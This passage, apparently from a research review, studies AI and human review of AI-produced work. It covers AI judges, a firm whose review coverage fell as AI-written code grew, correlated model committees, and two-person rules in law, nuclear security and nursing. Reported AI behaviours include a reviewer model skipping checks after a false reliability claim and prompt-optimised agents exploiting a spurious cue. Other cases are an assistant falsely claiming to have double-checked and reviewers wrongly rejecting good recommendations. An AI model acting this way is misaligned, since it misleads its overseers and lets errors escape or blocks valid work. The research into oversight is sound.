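These models also take the supply of reviewers as given, but scientific reviewers are mostly volunteers. In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) models them as choosing how much time to give based on how much they expect it to contribute to science. An ambitious paper used to be a sign of a strong researcher because weaker ones found that imitating it took too much effort. As AI makes papers easier to produce, editors find it harder to tell strong researchers from weak ones and send more weak work to reviewers. An hour of reviewing then contributes less, so reviewers may offer fewer hours. If editors could observe quality directly, making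 papers easier to produce would not reduce the supply of reviewing and could increase it.

### An AI judge between the worker and the human

A common response to a long queue is to have another AI filter the output before people see it. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, model a chain of AI workers, AI judges and human reviewers. Some or all of the workers' outputs go through a judge, and a human makes the final decision. Anything a judge or a human rejects goes back to a worker, which tries again with the same chance of error.

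In the main example, 30% of outputs are wrong. The judge rejects 10% of the correct outputs and approves 20% of the wrong ones. Without the judge, humans review all 100 of every 100 outputs and approve 70. With it, they review 69 and approve 63. The judge sends back 24 wrong outputs, but also 7 correct ones, which the workers redo unnecessarily. Per finished task, the judge reduces human reviews from 1.43 to 1.10 but raises worker attempts from 1.43 to 1.59.

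The judge's wrongful approvals therefore use human time, while its wrongful rejections use worker time. Which error is worse depends on whose time is scarce. The next table uses Lin and Zhang's capacities, taking their unit of time as an hour. The workers can produce 100 outputs an hour, the judges can screen 90, and each human can review 10.

| Human reviewers | Best share of outputs to screen | Tasks finished per hour at that share | With no screening | With as much screening as possible |
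|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 45.7 | 35 | 45.7 |
| 7 | 92% | 62.2 | 49 | 62.2 |
| 9 | 32% | 67.7 | 63 | 63.7 |
| 10 | 0% | 70 | 70 | 63.7 |

With five humans, the workers have enough spare time to redo correct outputs that the judges reject, so it is best to screen everything. With seven, the judges are also at full capacity, and the outputs they can't screen go straight to humans. With nine, the workers have no spare time, so redoing a wrongly rejected output takes time from a new task. The best policy then leaves the judges idle almost two thirds of the time. Ten humans can review everything the workers produce, which makes screening by the judges counterproductive.

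The bottleneck also determines which tasks to screen first. Lin and Zhang compare a strict judge, which rejects 15% of correct outputs and approves 10% of wrong ones, with a lenient judge, which rejects 5% of correct outputs and approves 40% of wrong ones. When humans are scarce, tasks with the strict judge should go first, because 95% of the outputs it approves are correct, compared with 85% for the lenient judge. When workers are scarce, tasks with the lenient judge should go first, because only 16% of the outputs it rejects are correct, compared with 28% for the strict judge.

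Lin and Zhang look for the routing that finishes the most tasks. Their human reviewers don't choose how hard to work and never make mistakes, so no error escapes under any routing. Bartolucci and Vivo's effort rule suggests what would happen if the humans did choose. In the main example, 9% of the outputs that pass the judge are wrong, compared with 30% of unscreened ones. A human with an effort cutoff of 5% would reduce the risk to 5% in both cases, but spend less time on the screened outputs. For this human, the judge would lower the escape rate only if the shorter queue left the human less pressed for time and so lowered the cutoff. A human with a cutoff of 10% would approve screened outputs unread, and 9% would escape instead of the 10% that would escape without the judge.

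### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI.

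The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The median size of a change also rose, from 35 to 61 lines.

| Share of changes that received | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
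| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this if reviewers had a fixed amount of careful attention to give. Among changes that received a human comment, the slowest tenth initially took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Waiting times across all changes recovered, but only because more changes skipped careful human review.

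This fits the prediction that reviewers check less when the queue grows, but there are other explanations. AI reviewers arrived at about the same time, so people may have checked less because they expected the software to catch the errors, which would be free-riding. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically, which was not the reviewers' choice. And a reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. The data cannot separate these explanations.

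### What reverts reveal about escaped errors

When a change causes trouble, developers can undo it with another change, called a revert. If lax review had let many more errors through, reverts should have become more common, but He and colleagues found that they fell slightly as a share of all changes. In the week after completing an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than in the week after completing other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. The extra bug fixes therefore seem to reflect developers being busier in general rather than having more mistakes to fix.

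An escaped error leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change, and undoes that change instead of repairing it. If 2% of changes contain an escaped error and developers revert half of those, they revert 1% of all changes. If the escape rate doubles to 4% but developers revert only a quarter of the faulty changes, the revert rate is still 1%. This could happen if people who read less of the code also notice fewer of its faults. Growth in output also lowers the ratio of reverts to current changes, because reverts come later than the changes they undo. If developers revert 2% of each month's changes a month later and output grows by 10% a month, reverts equal only about 1.8% of the current month's changes.

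Reverts are better at revealing errors that break a product immediately, since developers notice those quickly and have good reason to undo them. He and colleagues therefore treat their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out hidden defects or code that is harder to maintain. The revert rate may also have stayed steady because the AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or because the changes that skipped human review were the safest ones, as they should be under the effort cutoff. To find out, the company could have engineers carefully re-examine a random sample of completed changes, including some that no person had reviewed, and count the errors.

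## AI models as the reviewers

By the end of that study, AI systems were reviewing most of the company's code changes. Experimenters can set the true error rate for such reviewers, state the cost of each error, and log every figure they look up, which is rarely possible with people. The results in this section are about language models and are not evidence of how people review. A language model doesn't lose money or a job when it misses an error, so its error cost is usually a number in its instructions.

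### How many figures to look up

Lijo had one AI model check financial briefs that another had drafted. Each brief gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all. The figures came from quarterly filings newer than the models' training data, so the reviewer could not know them from memory. Lijo put one wrong figure into some drafts, such as a number from an earlier quarter or from another company. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time. Its instructions were to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each error that got through as 10 hours lost.

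Lijo first fixed the number of lookups. The reviewer caught none of the wrong figures with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The first lookup helped the most because the reviewer was good at picking a suspicious figure, finding the error about twice as often as a random choice would have. Each later lookup added 8 or 9 percentage points.

Lijo's best-fitting version of the detection curve from the two-checker model predicts that one, three and nine lookups would catch about 28%, 62% and 95% of errors. It fits the results slightly better than a straight line does, but it doesn't account for the fact that nine lookups are enough to check every figure in a brief with nine figures. There were only 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups, so the gap between the predicted 62% and the observed 48% may be due to chance.

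One lookup takes 3 minutes and catches 32% of errors that would each waste 600 minutes, so it is worthwhile if more than 1.6% of drafts contain an error. Going from one lookup to nine takes another 24 minutes and catches the other 68%, which is worthwhile if more than 5.9% of drafts contain one. Of the amounts Lijo tested, the best choice is therefore no lookups below 1.6%, one between 1.6% and 5.9%, and nine above that.

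### Checking everything or nothing

Lijo then told the reviewer the true error rate and let it decide how many of the nine figures to look up. Average effort rose with the logarithm of the error rate, as the model predicts, with about five more lookups for each tenfold increase. But in 96% of the 120 reviews, the reviewer looked up either none of the figures or all of them. When 2% of drafts contained an error, it looked up nothing in three quarters of reviews. At 5%, it looked up every figure in 54% of reviews, and at 10% and above it always did.

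The reviewer seems to have considered only a full check or no check. A full check takes 27 minutes and no check loses an average of 600 minutes times the error rate, so the two break even at an error rate of 4.5%. At an error rate of 2%, the reviewer wrote out this comparison in all 20 of the reviews in which it made at most one lookup. Ignoring partial checks did little harm. At 5%, a single lookup would have taken 23.4 minutes on average, including time lost to escaped errors, compared with 27 for a full check and 30 for no check. At 2%, it would have saved less than a minute compared with no check.

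All-or-nothing checking changes which errors escape. Lijo could not confirm the two-checker model's constant escape rate, because a full check of nine figures missed no errors. If a reviewer leaves three quarters of drafts unread when the error rate is 2%, it should let errors through in about 1.5% of drafts, but in none when the error rate is 10% or 30%. A more reliable drafter would then lead to worse final briefs. The experiment didn't measure this directly, because the small sample of drafts at 2% contained no wrong figures.

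### A reviewer with the wrong error rate

In another test, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure, but Lijo told the reviewer that only 3% did. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 drafts, though it had always looked up something when given the correct rate. It missed errors in 22.5% of the drafts, compared with none when it had the correct rate. Based on the times given in its instructions, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking but caused 135 minutes of later work per draft.

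All of the harm came from reduced effort. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. This supports the prediction that a reviewer who trusts a drafter too much works faster and lets more errors through.

Lijo also added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but the escape rate was still 17.5%. In 26 of these 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing. If it had acted on that doubt, it would have checked, because even a 6% chance that the true rate was 30% would have raised the expected error rate above 4.5%. When the reviewer had no information about the drafter, it checked every line of all 20 drafts it received, so the false figure was worse than no figure, even with the warning.

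Those 20 full checks found nothing to correct. The drafter, the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so having Haiku draft and Sonnet review gave the same quality as having Sonnet write the brief alone, at 2.2 times the cost. Lijo gives a rule for when such reviews can stop. If someone has carefully audited n drafts and found no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. About 67 clean audits put the rate below 4.5%, and 140 put it below 2.1%. The reviews were unnecessary at these prices, but nobody could have known that without first checking many drafts.

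The experiment tested a single reviewer model on planted errors, with the costs of errors stated in the instructions. A model that had to judge for itself how much an error mattered might not switch as neatly.

### Paying to protect another agent

Lijo's reviewer worked alone, but the two AI agents in Malenfant's game depend on each other. Each has to choose from four options with visible values, but one option is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, and to do so it must give up a reward of 0.35 for a task of its own and pay a fee. It can then post a warning.

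Malenfant first fixed the other agent's behaviour, so that paying always produced a team success worth 1 in total. An agent that receives a share α of this gains α by paying, and loses the fee k and the 0.35. Paying therefore makes it better off only if

α > 0.35 + k.

With a fee of 0.10, its share must be above 45%. The team gains 0.55 from the payment whatever the share. Each model made 3,015 decisions at different fees and shares. The next table gives the percentage of decisions in which each model paid.

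| Model | Share 5 points below the cutoff | Share at the cutoff | Share 5 points above | All cases where paying left it worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% | 46% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 67% | 79% | 99% | 70% |
| Fable 5 | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Every model ranked the payoffs correctly at least 99.7% of the time, so arithmetic errors don't explain the differences. In its written explanations, Fable typically acknowledged that paying would leave it slightly worse off, then said it would not trade another agent's safety for a small gain. Just below the cutoff, Opus usually chose the option with the higher payoff for itself, but it paid more often further below the cutoff, where it had more to lose. As Malenfant points out, written explanations don't establish what caused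 a choice.

A model's willingness to pay in this simplified test poorly predicted its behaviour in the full game, where the other agent also chose freely and each had to write and use the warnings. At a fee of 0.10, Sol paid every time and its team always succeeded. Fable paid in only 27% of cases, and its team never succeeded at any fee. About half of Fable's attempts also broke the game's format rules.

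The full game has the same structure as the earlier example of two reviewers who must both be careful for a good draft to pass. If both agents pay the fee of 0.10, each receives 0.55, and if neither pays, each receives 0.35. If only one pays, it has a net loss of 0.10 and the other receives 0.50. Both paying and neither paying are equilibria, but paying is better for an agent only if it thinks the other is at least 90% likely to pay.

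When the fee is between 0.15 and 0.30, both agents are better off if both pay, but each would gain by stopping. Sol still paid in 70% to 80% of cases at fees from 0.20 to 0.30, but in only 4% at a fee of 0.40. Sol had followed its own payoff exactly in the simplified test, but here it came closer to doing what was best for the pair.

Larger teams need everyone to pay, so a single agent that doesn't pay makes the team fail. With ten agents and a fee of 0.10, paying is in an agent's interest only if each of the others is almost 99% likely to pay. Opus paid in 90% of cases in teams of two but only 15% in teams of ten, as the theory would suggest. Sol still paid in 96% of cases in teams of ten. At that rate, the chance that all nine others pay is only 69%, well below the 90% needed to justify paying out of self-interest. Sol's teams succeeded 69% of the time, and Opus's teams of six or more never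 succeeded.

### When an agent can guess without checking

Checking is worth less to an agent that can predict what it would find. In the standard game, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, but nobody told the agents this. Malenfant used a program that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score. With the rewritten instructions, Muse's team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of cases in which Muse chose to check fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new instructions included a rule to avoid the option with the highest visible value.

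Malenfant then changed where the hazards were but kept the instructions the same. Team success fell to 12.5% when value no longer predicted which option was unsafe, and to zero when the lowest-value option was the unsafe one. With its original instructions, Muse succeeded in 89% of the first set of cases and 100% of the second.

Opus ended up with three sets of instructions that all achieved 100% in the standard game, so anyone judging by those results would have rated them equally. One set had it check every time, and it still succeeded every time after the hazards moved. The other two hardly ever had it check, and they failed in the same way as Muse's.

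Malenfant addressed this by writing the instructions using groups of cases that looked identical but had different unsafe options, so that no visible clue could replace a check. Muse and Opus then checked every time and succeeded whichever options were unsafe. Some of these checks were unnecessary, because Opus would have done just as well without them when the lowest-value option was the unsafe one.

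### Strictness and the look of careful work

Neither of these experiments was designed to measure wrongful rejections. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured them along with wrongful approvals by asking five language models to approve or reject restaurant recommendations. In one of the 19 tasks, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. An AI assistant recommended either a restaurant that met every requirement or one that failed exactly one of them. The reviewing models also saw customer comments, which always included the one that revealed the failure if there was one.

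The researchers varied how much the assistant appeared to have checked. Some reviewers saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a short, detailed or very detailed account of the steps behind it. In the most detailed account of a bad recommendation, the assistant falsely claimed to have double-checked the requirement that the restaurant failed.

These accounts did not persuade the reviewers to approve bad recommendations. When the comments did not name the restaurants they described, wrongful approvals fell from 1.4% with no account to zero with a detailed one, but wrongful rejections rose from 39% to 60%. A signal detection analysis showed that the reviewers' ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones hardly changed, while their decision cutoff fell.

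Lijo's reviewer reacted to reassurance in the opposite way, by checking less. The results are compatible because the experiments tested different choices. Lijo's reviewer had to spend effort to see the evidence, whereas Chen and colleagues gave their reviewer all of it. Their experiment therefore can't show whether an impressive account would make a reviewer search less for an error that was harder to find.

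Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed account is worthwhile only if a missed error is about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. The published rates give the same ratio for their mix of 500 good and 500 bad recommendations. The account prevents 7 wrongful approvals (1.4% of 500) and causes 105 wrongful rejections (21% of 500), or 15 wrongful rejections for each wrongful approval prevented.

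That ratio assumes that half of the recommendations are bad. If one in ten were bad, the account would prevent 1.4 wrongful approvals per 1,000 recommendations and cause 189 wrongful rejections, so a missed error would have to cost 135 times as much as a false alarm. If only 1% were bad, as in the insurer's first example, the ratio would be almost 1,500. The estimate is also fragile because it depends on very few missed errors. The design allowed for 285 judgments of bad recommendations without an account, so a 1.4% rate means the reviewers missed about four. If they had missed two, the ratio with half of the recommendations bad would have been 30.

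The models differed widely around these averages. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next wrongly rejected 96% of good recommendations with the most detailed account, up from 58% with no account. Two Claude Opus models rejected between 22% and 37% throughout. Qwen's stated confidence did not help identify its errors, averaging 94 out of 100 when it rejected a good recommendation and 95 when it approved one.

In about 60% of the wrongful rejections, the reviewer's stated reason was that it could not tell which restaurant a comment described. When the researchers labelled each comment with the restaurant's name, that reason disappeared and Qwen's rate with the most detailed account fell from 96% to 65%. But among the three models that had reacted strongly, more detailed accounts still led to more rejections. In about half of the remaining wrongful rejections, the stated reason was that no comment confirmed a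 particular requirement.

### Committees that make the same mistakes

Another way to deal with an unreliable AI reviewer is to ask several and count their votes. As the first section explained, asking the same model repeatedly adds almost nothing. Li and Hai also tested committees of different models, using 174,384 votes by 28 language models on factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer code and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions.

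Their model treats each vote as the result of a factor that all reviewers share and another that is particular to each. The correlation ρ is the fraction of the variation that comes from the shared factor. If each reviewer is right with probability p, above one half, the error rate of a majority vote cannot fall below

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

however many reviewers vote, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average correlation between models from different families was about 0.6. With that correlation and reviewers who are right 80% of the time, even an unlimited number of them would be wrong 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one reviewer. If their errors were independent, the error rate would approach zero.

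Reviewers may also share more of their errors on bad items than on good ones, which can change how many approvals the committee should require. Suppose three AI reviewers each approve 90% of good drafts and 10% of bad ones. There are 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are bad. A wrongful approval costs 100 and a wrongful rejection costs 1. Each reviewer's error rates are the same in two cases. In the first, all errors are independent. In the second, 8% of bad drafts contain a forged document that fools all three reviewers, and each reviewer approves about 2% of the other bad drafts.

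| Approvals required | Good drafts blocked | Bad drafts approved, independent errors | Loss | Bad drafts approved, shared errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 243.9 | 0.1 | 254 | 8.0 | 1,044 |
| Two | 25.2 | 2.8 | 305 | 8.1 | 838 |
| One | 0.9 | 27.1 | 2,711 | 13.9 | 1,388 |

The insurer should require all three approvals if the reviewers' errors are independent, but only two if the reviewers share errors on bad drafts. In that case, the third approval would still block 219 more good drafts but would stop only about one more bad draft in every 8,000 drafts, because the forgeries that fool two reviewers also fool the third.

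Unanimous approval can even be weaker evidence of quality than a split vote. When reviewers share errors, 1.2% of the drafts that all three approve are bad, compared with 0.06% of those that exactly two approve. This is because a draft that one reviewer rejects probably doesn't contain one of the forgeries that fool everybody. Li and Hai show that the same can happen in their model when errors are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones, and give an example in which approval by all nine members of a committee is weaker evidence than approval by eight.

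The measured correlations averaged 0.58 for good items and 0.60 for bad ones, but the gap was larger for some pairs of models. Li and Hai estimated error rates and correlations from half of the items and used them to choose voting rules for the other half. Simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the number of approvals required according to the costs of the two errors, while assuming independence, reduced this to 52.50. Also accounting for the correlations reduced it to 50.77 and changed the chosen rule in 41% of cases. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from allowing for unequal costs.

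After allowing for ability and the type of task, Li and Hai found no clear difference in how independent errors were between pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families. Increasing the committee from 3 members to 25 reduced losses by 21% on factual claims, 13% on code and 11% on the misconception questions, but increased them by 3% on mathematics, where many of the smaller models were close to guessing.

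The models in these committees gave one-word answers without reasoning first. When five of the models reasoned before voting on factual claims, the correlation between repeated answers from the same model fell from 1.00 to about 0.80. That is still higher than the 0.38 that Li and Hai measured between different models that reasoned about the same kind of claim.

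## Rules that require a second person to confirm

Adding more AI models to a committee helps little when they make the same mistakes. Some laws and safety rules instead require a second person to confirm a decision. The European Union's AI Act has such a rule for remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Recital 17* describes this as identifying people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. For example, a stadium might scan faces at its gates to look for banned fans.

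Under Article 14(5) of the Act, an organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until two or more "natural persons" have "separately verified and confirmed" it (official text, European Commission's *Article 14* page). Each of them must be competent, trained and authorised to do this. A natural person is a human being, so a second AI model would not count.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if two checks are disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

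Nobody has to follow the rule yet, so there is no evidence of how it works in practice. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the requirements for this group of high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), was adopted that July and cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. It did not change the wording of Article 14(5).

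### What "separately verified" demands

The rule creates a veto chain to guard against wrongful approval, which here means confirming a match between two different people. *Recital 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies the rule on the grounds that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person concerned. (A recital explains a law's purpose but does not itself impose duties.) The rule does nothing to prevent wrongful rejections, where a reviewer dismisses a correct match.

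"Separately verified" suggests that each person must examine the evidence and reach their own conclusion. But Article 14(5) does not specify how long they must look, what they must look at, or whether the second person may see the first one's answer. Under the recital, both people may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator. It could be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically, and the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay.

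A log can record that two people pressed a button, but not whether either of them compared the faces. Suppose 1% of the system's matches are false, and a careful check takes 3 minutes and catches 80% of them. Suppose also that the two reviewers' errors are independent, and that each minds a false identification as much as losing 1,000 minutes of their own time. One careful check is then worth 8 minutes to a reviewer on average (1% × 80% × 1,000), which is more than the 3 minutes it takes. A second check can catch only what the first one missed, so it is worth 1.6 minutes on average (1% × 20% × 80% × 1,000), which is less than the 3 minutes it takes.

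One reviewer therefore checks and the other confirms without looking. The log contains two confirmations, but 20% of false matches get through, the same as with a single reviewer. Both would check only if each stood to lose at least 1,875 minutes, or about 31 hours, from a false identification.

The rule is also weaker if the second reviewer can see the first one's answer and rely on it. An organisation can avoid this by having each reviewer work from the original images and record an answer before seeing the other's. Even then, both know that the system proposed a match, and if the system is usually right, both have the same reason to trust it.

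### Can extra guards make a nuclear plant less safe?

The best-known argument about adding people for safety concerns nuclear security. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States quickly deployed more guards at its nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that the extra guards could make the facilities less secure. He identified three ways this could happen, and Ghaffarzadegan later simulated them in *How a System Backfires*.

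Adding backups can increase the risk of a common-mode error, a single fault that defeats every backup at once. An aircraft with four engines is less likely to lose all its power than one with two, but it is more likely to have an engine catch fire and bring down the aircraft. Similarly, each additional guard could be secretly working for the attackers.

Another problem is shirking, where guards free-ride on one another. The last is overcompensation. Managers who feel safer may take on more dangerous work, such as running more risky facilities, which uses up the extra protection.

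Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that these arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that more guards would fail to help, and that Sagan had not claimed otherwise. Whether more guards help depends on how strong each effect is, and no public data existed on that.

Bunn showed how much the effect of adding guards depends on the assumptions. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard stops an attack 75% of the time, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compared this with models in which each extra guard multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. In a fourth model, a lone guard is 10% effective, and each extra guard makes every guard 1.2 times as effective, up to a force of ten. The table gives the chance that at least one guard stops the attack, calculated from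 these assumptions.

| Guards | Minus 15 points each time | Times 0.85 | Times 0.95 | Guards strengthen one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |

In Sagan's version, six guards are useless, which Bunn finds implausible because so many facilities employ large forces. But two guards do better than one in every column, including Sagan's. Shirking alone would cancel out the benefit of a second guard only if each guard's effectiveness fell from 75% to 50%. For reviewers who each catch 80% of false matches, that rate would have to fall to about 55%. These figures assume that the two people fail independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, less shirking would be enough to cancel out the benefit.

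Bunn also describes ways extra people can make each other more effective. Guards at some US plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and expected their colleagues to run too. With enough colleagues, they might stay and fight. The guards' efforts are then complements, like those of reviewers who must all be careful for a good item to pass.

A larger guard force can also make it easier to deal with a traitor. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the other four are in serious danger, but a force of 20 would be barely weakened. More guards also make it possible to enforce a two-person rule, under which nobody is left alone where one person could cause a catastrophe. Bunn notes that such rules are routine in handling nuclear weapons, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

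These rules have a different purpose from Article 14(5). A second guard can deter a traitor partly by being there, because the traitor has to act in front of a witness. A second reviewer of faces has to notice an honest mistake, which requires looking carefully as well as being present.

### What the simulation supported

Ghaffarzadegan's model starts with 8 guards at a site that needs 10. Managers hire more whenever security seems too low, but they take time to notice changes. Without any of Sagan's three effects, security rises to the desired level and stays there.

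Security rose at first as the guard force grew, but common-mode error made it fall before it reached the desired level. Infiltrators became more common because the managers' capacity to supervise guards stayed the same. The managers responded to the fall in security by hiring even more guards, which made infiltration worse.

Neither shirking nor overcompensation alone made the system backfire. Shirking wasted effort and made the damage from infiltration worse. Overcompensation reduced that damage in the short run, because managers used risky facilities less when security fell, but over a longer period they kept adding risky facilities until even weak attackers became a serious threat. Ghaffarzadegan concludes that the simulation supports Sagan's claims about common-mode error and shirking, but not his claim that overcompensation causes a backfire.

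The result for shirking depends on managers being able to keep hiring. In the model, 10 guards work at full effectiveness, but if there are 12, each is only 70% as effective, so together they do the work of 8.4. Managers can overcome this by hiring about 17 guards to do the work of 10. An organisation that must use exactly two reviewers can't add more, so it has to deal with shirking in some other way.

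These numbers are assumptions, so the simulation shows what could happen rather than how often it does. In the simulation, security reached the desired level when managers improved their ability to supervise guards while hiring more of them. Ghaffarzadegan's main recommendation is to do both together, which seems sensible for reviewers too.

Bunn proposed measuring the effects in exercises where mock attackers try to break into a facility. But guards know when such an exercise is taking place and are unlikely to shirk during it. Hospitals offer better evidence, because many nurses have to get a second check on certain medicines every day.

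### When a second nurse must check

A double-check is independent if each nurse checks the medicine without hearing the other's conclusions. It is primed if one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by naming the drug and the dose. A primed check still has a second nurse look at the medicine, but it can lead both nurses to make the same mistake.

In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney shadowed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 children. The hospital required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses, and its policy explained in detail how to do one. *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, an article by members of the research team, reports that only 1% of the required checks were independent. In 93% of cases, the nurses shared information as they checked, and in the rest they skipped the second check or left it incomplete.

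The required checks made no detectable difference. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without one. Many of these errors were minor, because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, they estimated that double-checking lowered the odds of an error by 11% (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 21% higher), so a modest benefit is possible.

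Only 36 of the required checks in the study were independent, too few to show whether independent checks work. The study also excluded doses given at the wrong time, so its results would not include any harm caused by waiting for a second nurse. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital.

The results were better when nurses could choose whether to get a second check. The hospital did not require one for 1,577 lower-risk doses, but nurses asked for one for 416 of them. They made 29 errors per 100 doses with a check and 37 without, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower with a check. Only seven of the 416 checks were independent, so independence can't explain the difference.

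One explanation is that nurses asked for help when they thought a mistake was likely, which gave the second nurse a reason to look carefully. This fits the effort cutoff. Less experienced nurses were also more likely to ask. But the checks were not random, and nurses who ask for a second opinion may be more careful in other ways.

Earlier evidence was no clearer. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that double-checking prevents more errors than single-checking. Of the three good-quality studies, one found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one reported only how often nurses followed the rule.

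Simulations can show more, because researchers know which errors they planted. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), pairs of nurses assigned to double-check found more errors than other pairs but still missed many. Seven of the 21 pairs assigned to double-check found a particular planted error, compared with two of the 22 other pairs.

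*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), a larger trial, compared single checks with properly independent double checks. 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through 41 two-hour simulations. The researchers planted errors among the medicines, and each pair used both methods in random order. The last column below shows what two nurses would catch if each found errors at the single-check rate and their misses were independent.

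| Nurses | Errors found, single check | Errors found, independent double-check | Expected from two independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Less than 5 years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Double-checking helped overall, but only about half as much as it would have if the two checkers missed errors independently. The gap could come from less effort, from errors that are hard for everyone to spot, or both. For experienced nurses, the result was close to what independent checking would produce. Nurses early in their careers found slightly fewer errors with a double-check than alone, but this difference was not statistically significant.

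The trial found evidence of reduced effort among these less experienced nurses. Their detection rate was 73% when they checked alone. This was 26% higher than when they were the first of two checkers, which implies a rate of roughly 58% in that role. If so, the second nurse found only about a fifth of the errors the first had missed.

In Cymek's X-ray experiment, by contrast, first inspectors worked at least as hard as people working alone. The nurses' results are closer to the two-checker model, in which someone who expects a later check does less. Experience may matter because experienced nurses are better at judging what could go wrong, or more confident about questioning a colleague. The trial's published summary does not show which explanation is right.

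Independent double-checking took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. The researchers concluded that the practice may be unsuitable as a universal rule, and that improving single checks could be more effective. A rule that applies only to experienced pairs might keep most of the benefit, but hospitals can't always find two experienced nurses at once.

Double-checking rules can be hard to follow on a busy ward. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review from 2026, lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and the lack of a second nurse as common obstacles. Nurses also skip checks that they consider unnecessary. A feasibility study in the United Kingdom, registered in the ISRCTN database of clinical studies, is testing ways to reduce routine double-checking and support safe single checks, ahead of a full randomised trial.

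### How well people catch false face matches

A nurse double-checking a medicine can compare the label with the prescription, but someone confirming a face match has to judge whether two unfamiliar faces belong to the same person. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested this judgment in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, using 801 untrained volunteers and four commercial face-recognition algorithms.

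Each algorithm gives a pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches. The researchers set thresholds at which the algorithm would wrongly match between one in 1,000 and one in a million pairs of different people. They chose the false matches with the highest scores from each of three ranges between these limits.

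Each untrained volunteer judged 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine showing different people and three showing the same person. Volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the least strict range, about 10% in the middle range and 21% in the strictest. So even in the strictest range, they caught about 80% of the algorithm's false matches. They also rejected about a third of the true matches, counting "I am not sure" as a rejection.

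Stricter settings leave false matches that are harder for reviewers to catch, because the people in them look more alike. Edakoth and colleagues warn that this could increase the risk in high-security uses such as law enforcement. But stricter settings also produce fewer false matches. In 10 million comparisons of different people, an algorithm set to one false match in 1,000 would produce 10,000 false matches, and at the study's rates one reviewer would accept about 880 of them. At a setting of one in 100,000, the algorithm would produce 100, and the reviewer would accept about 21.

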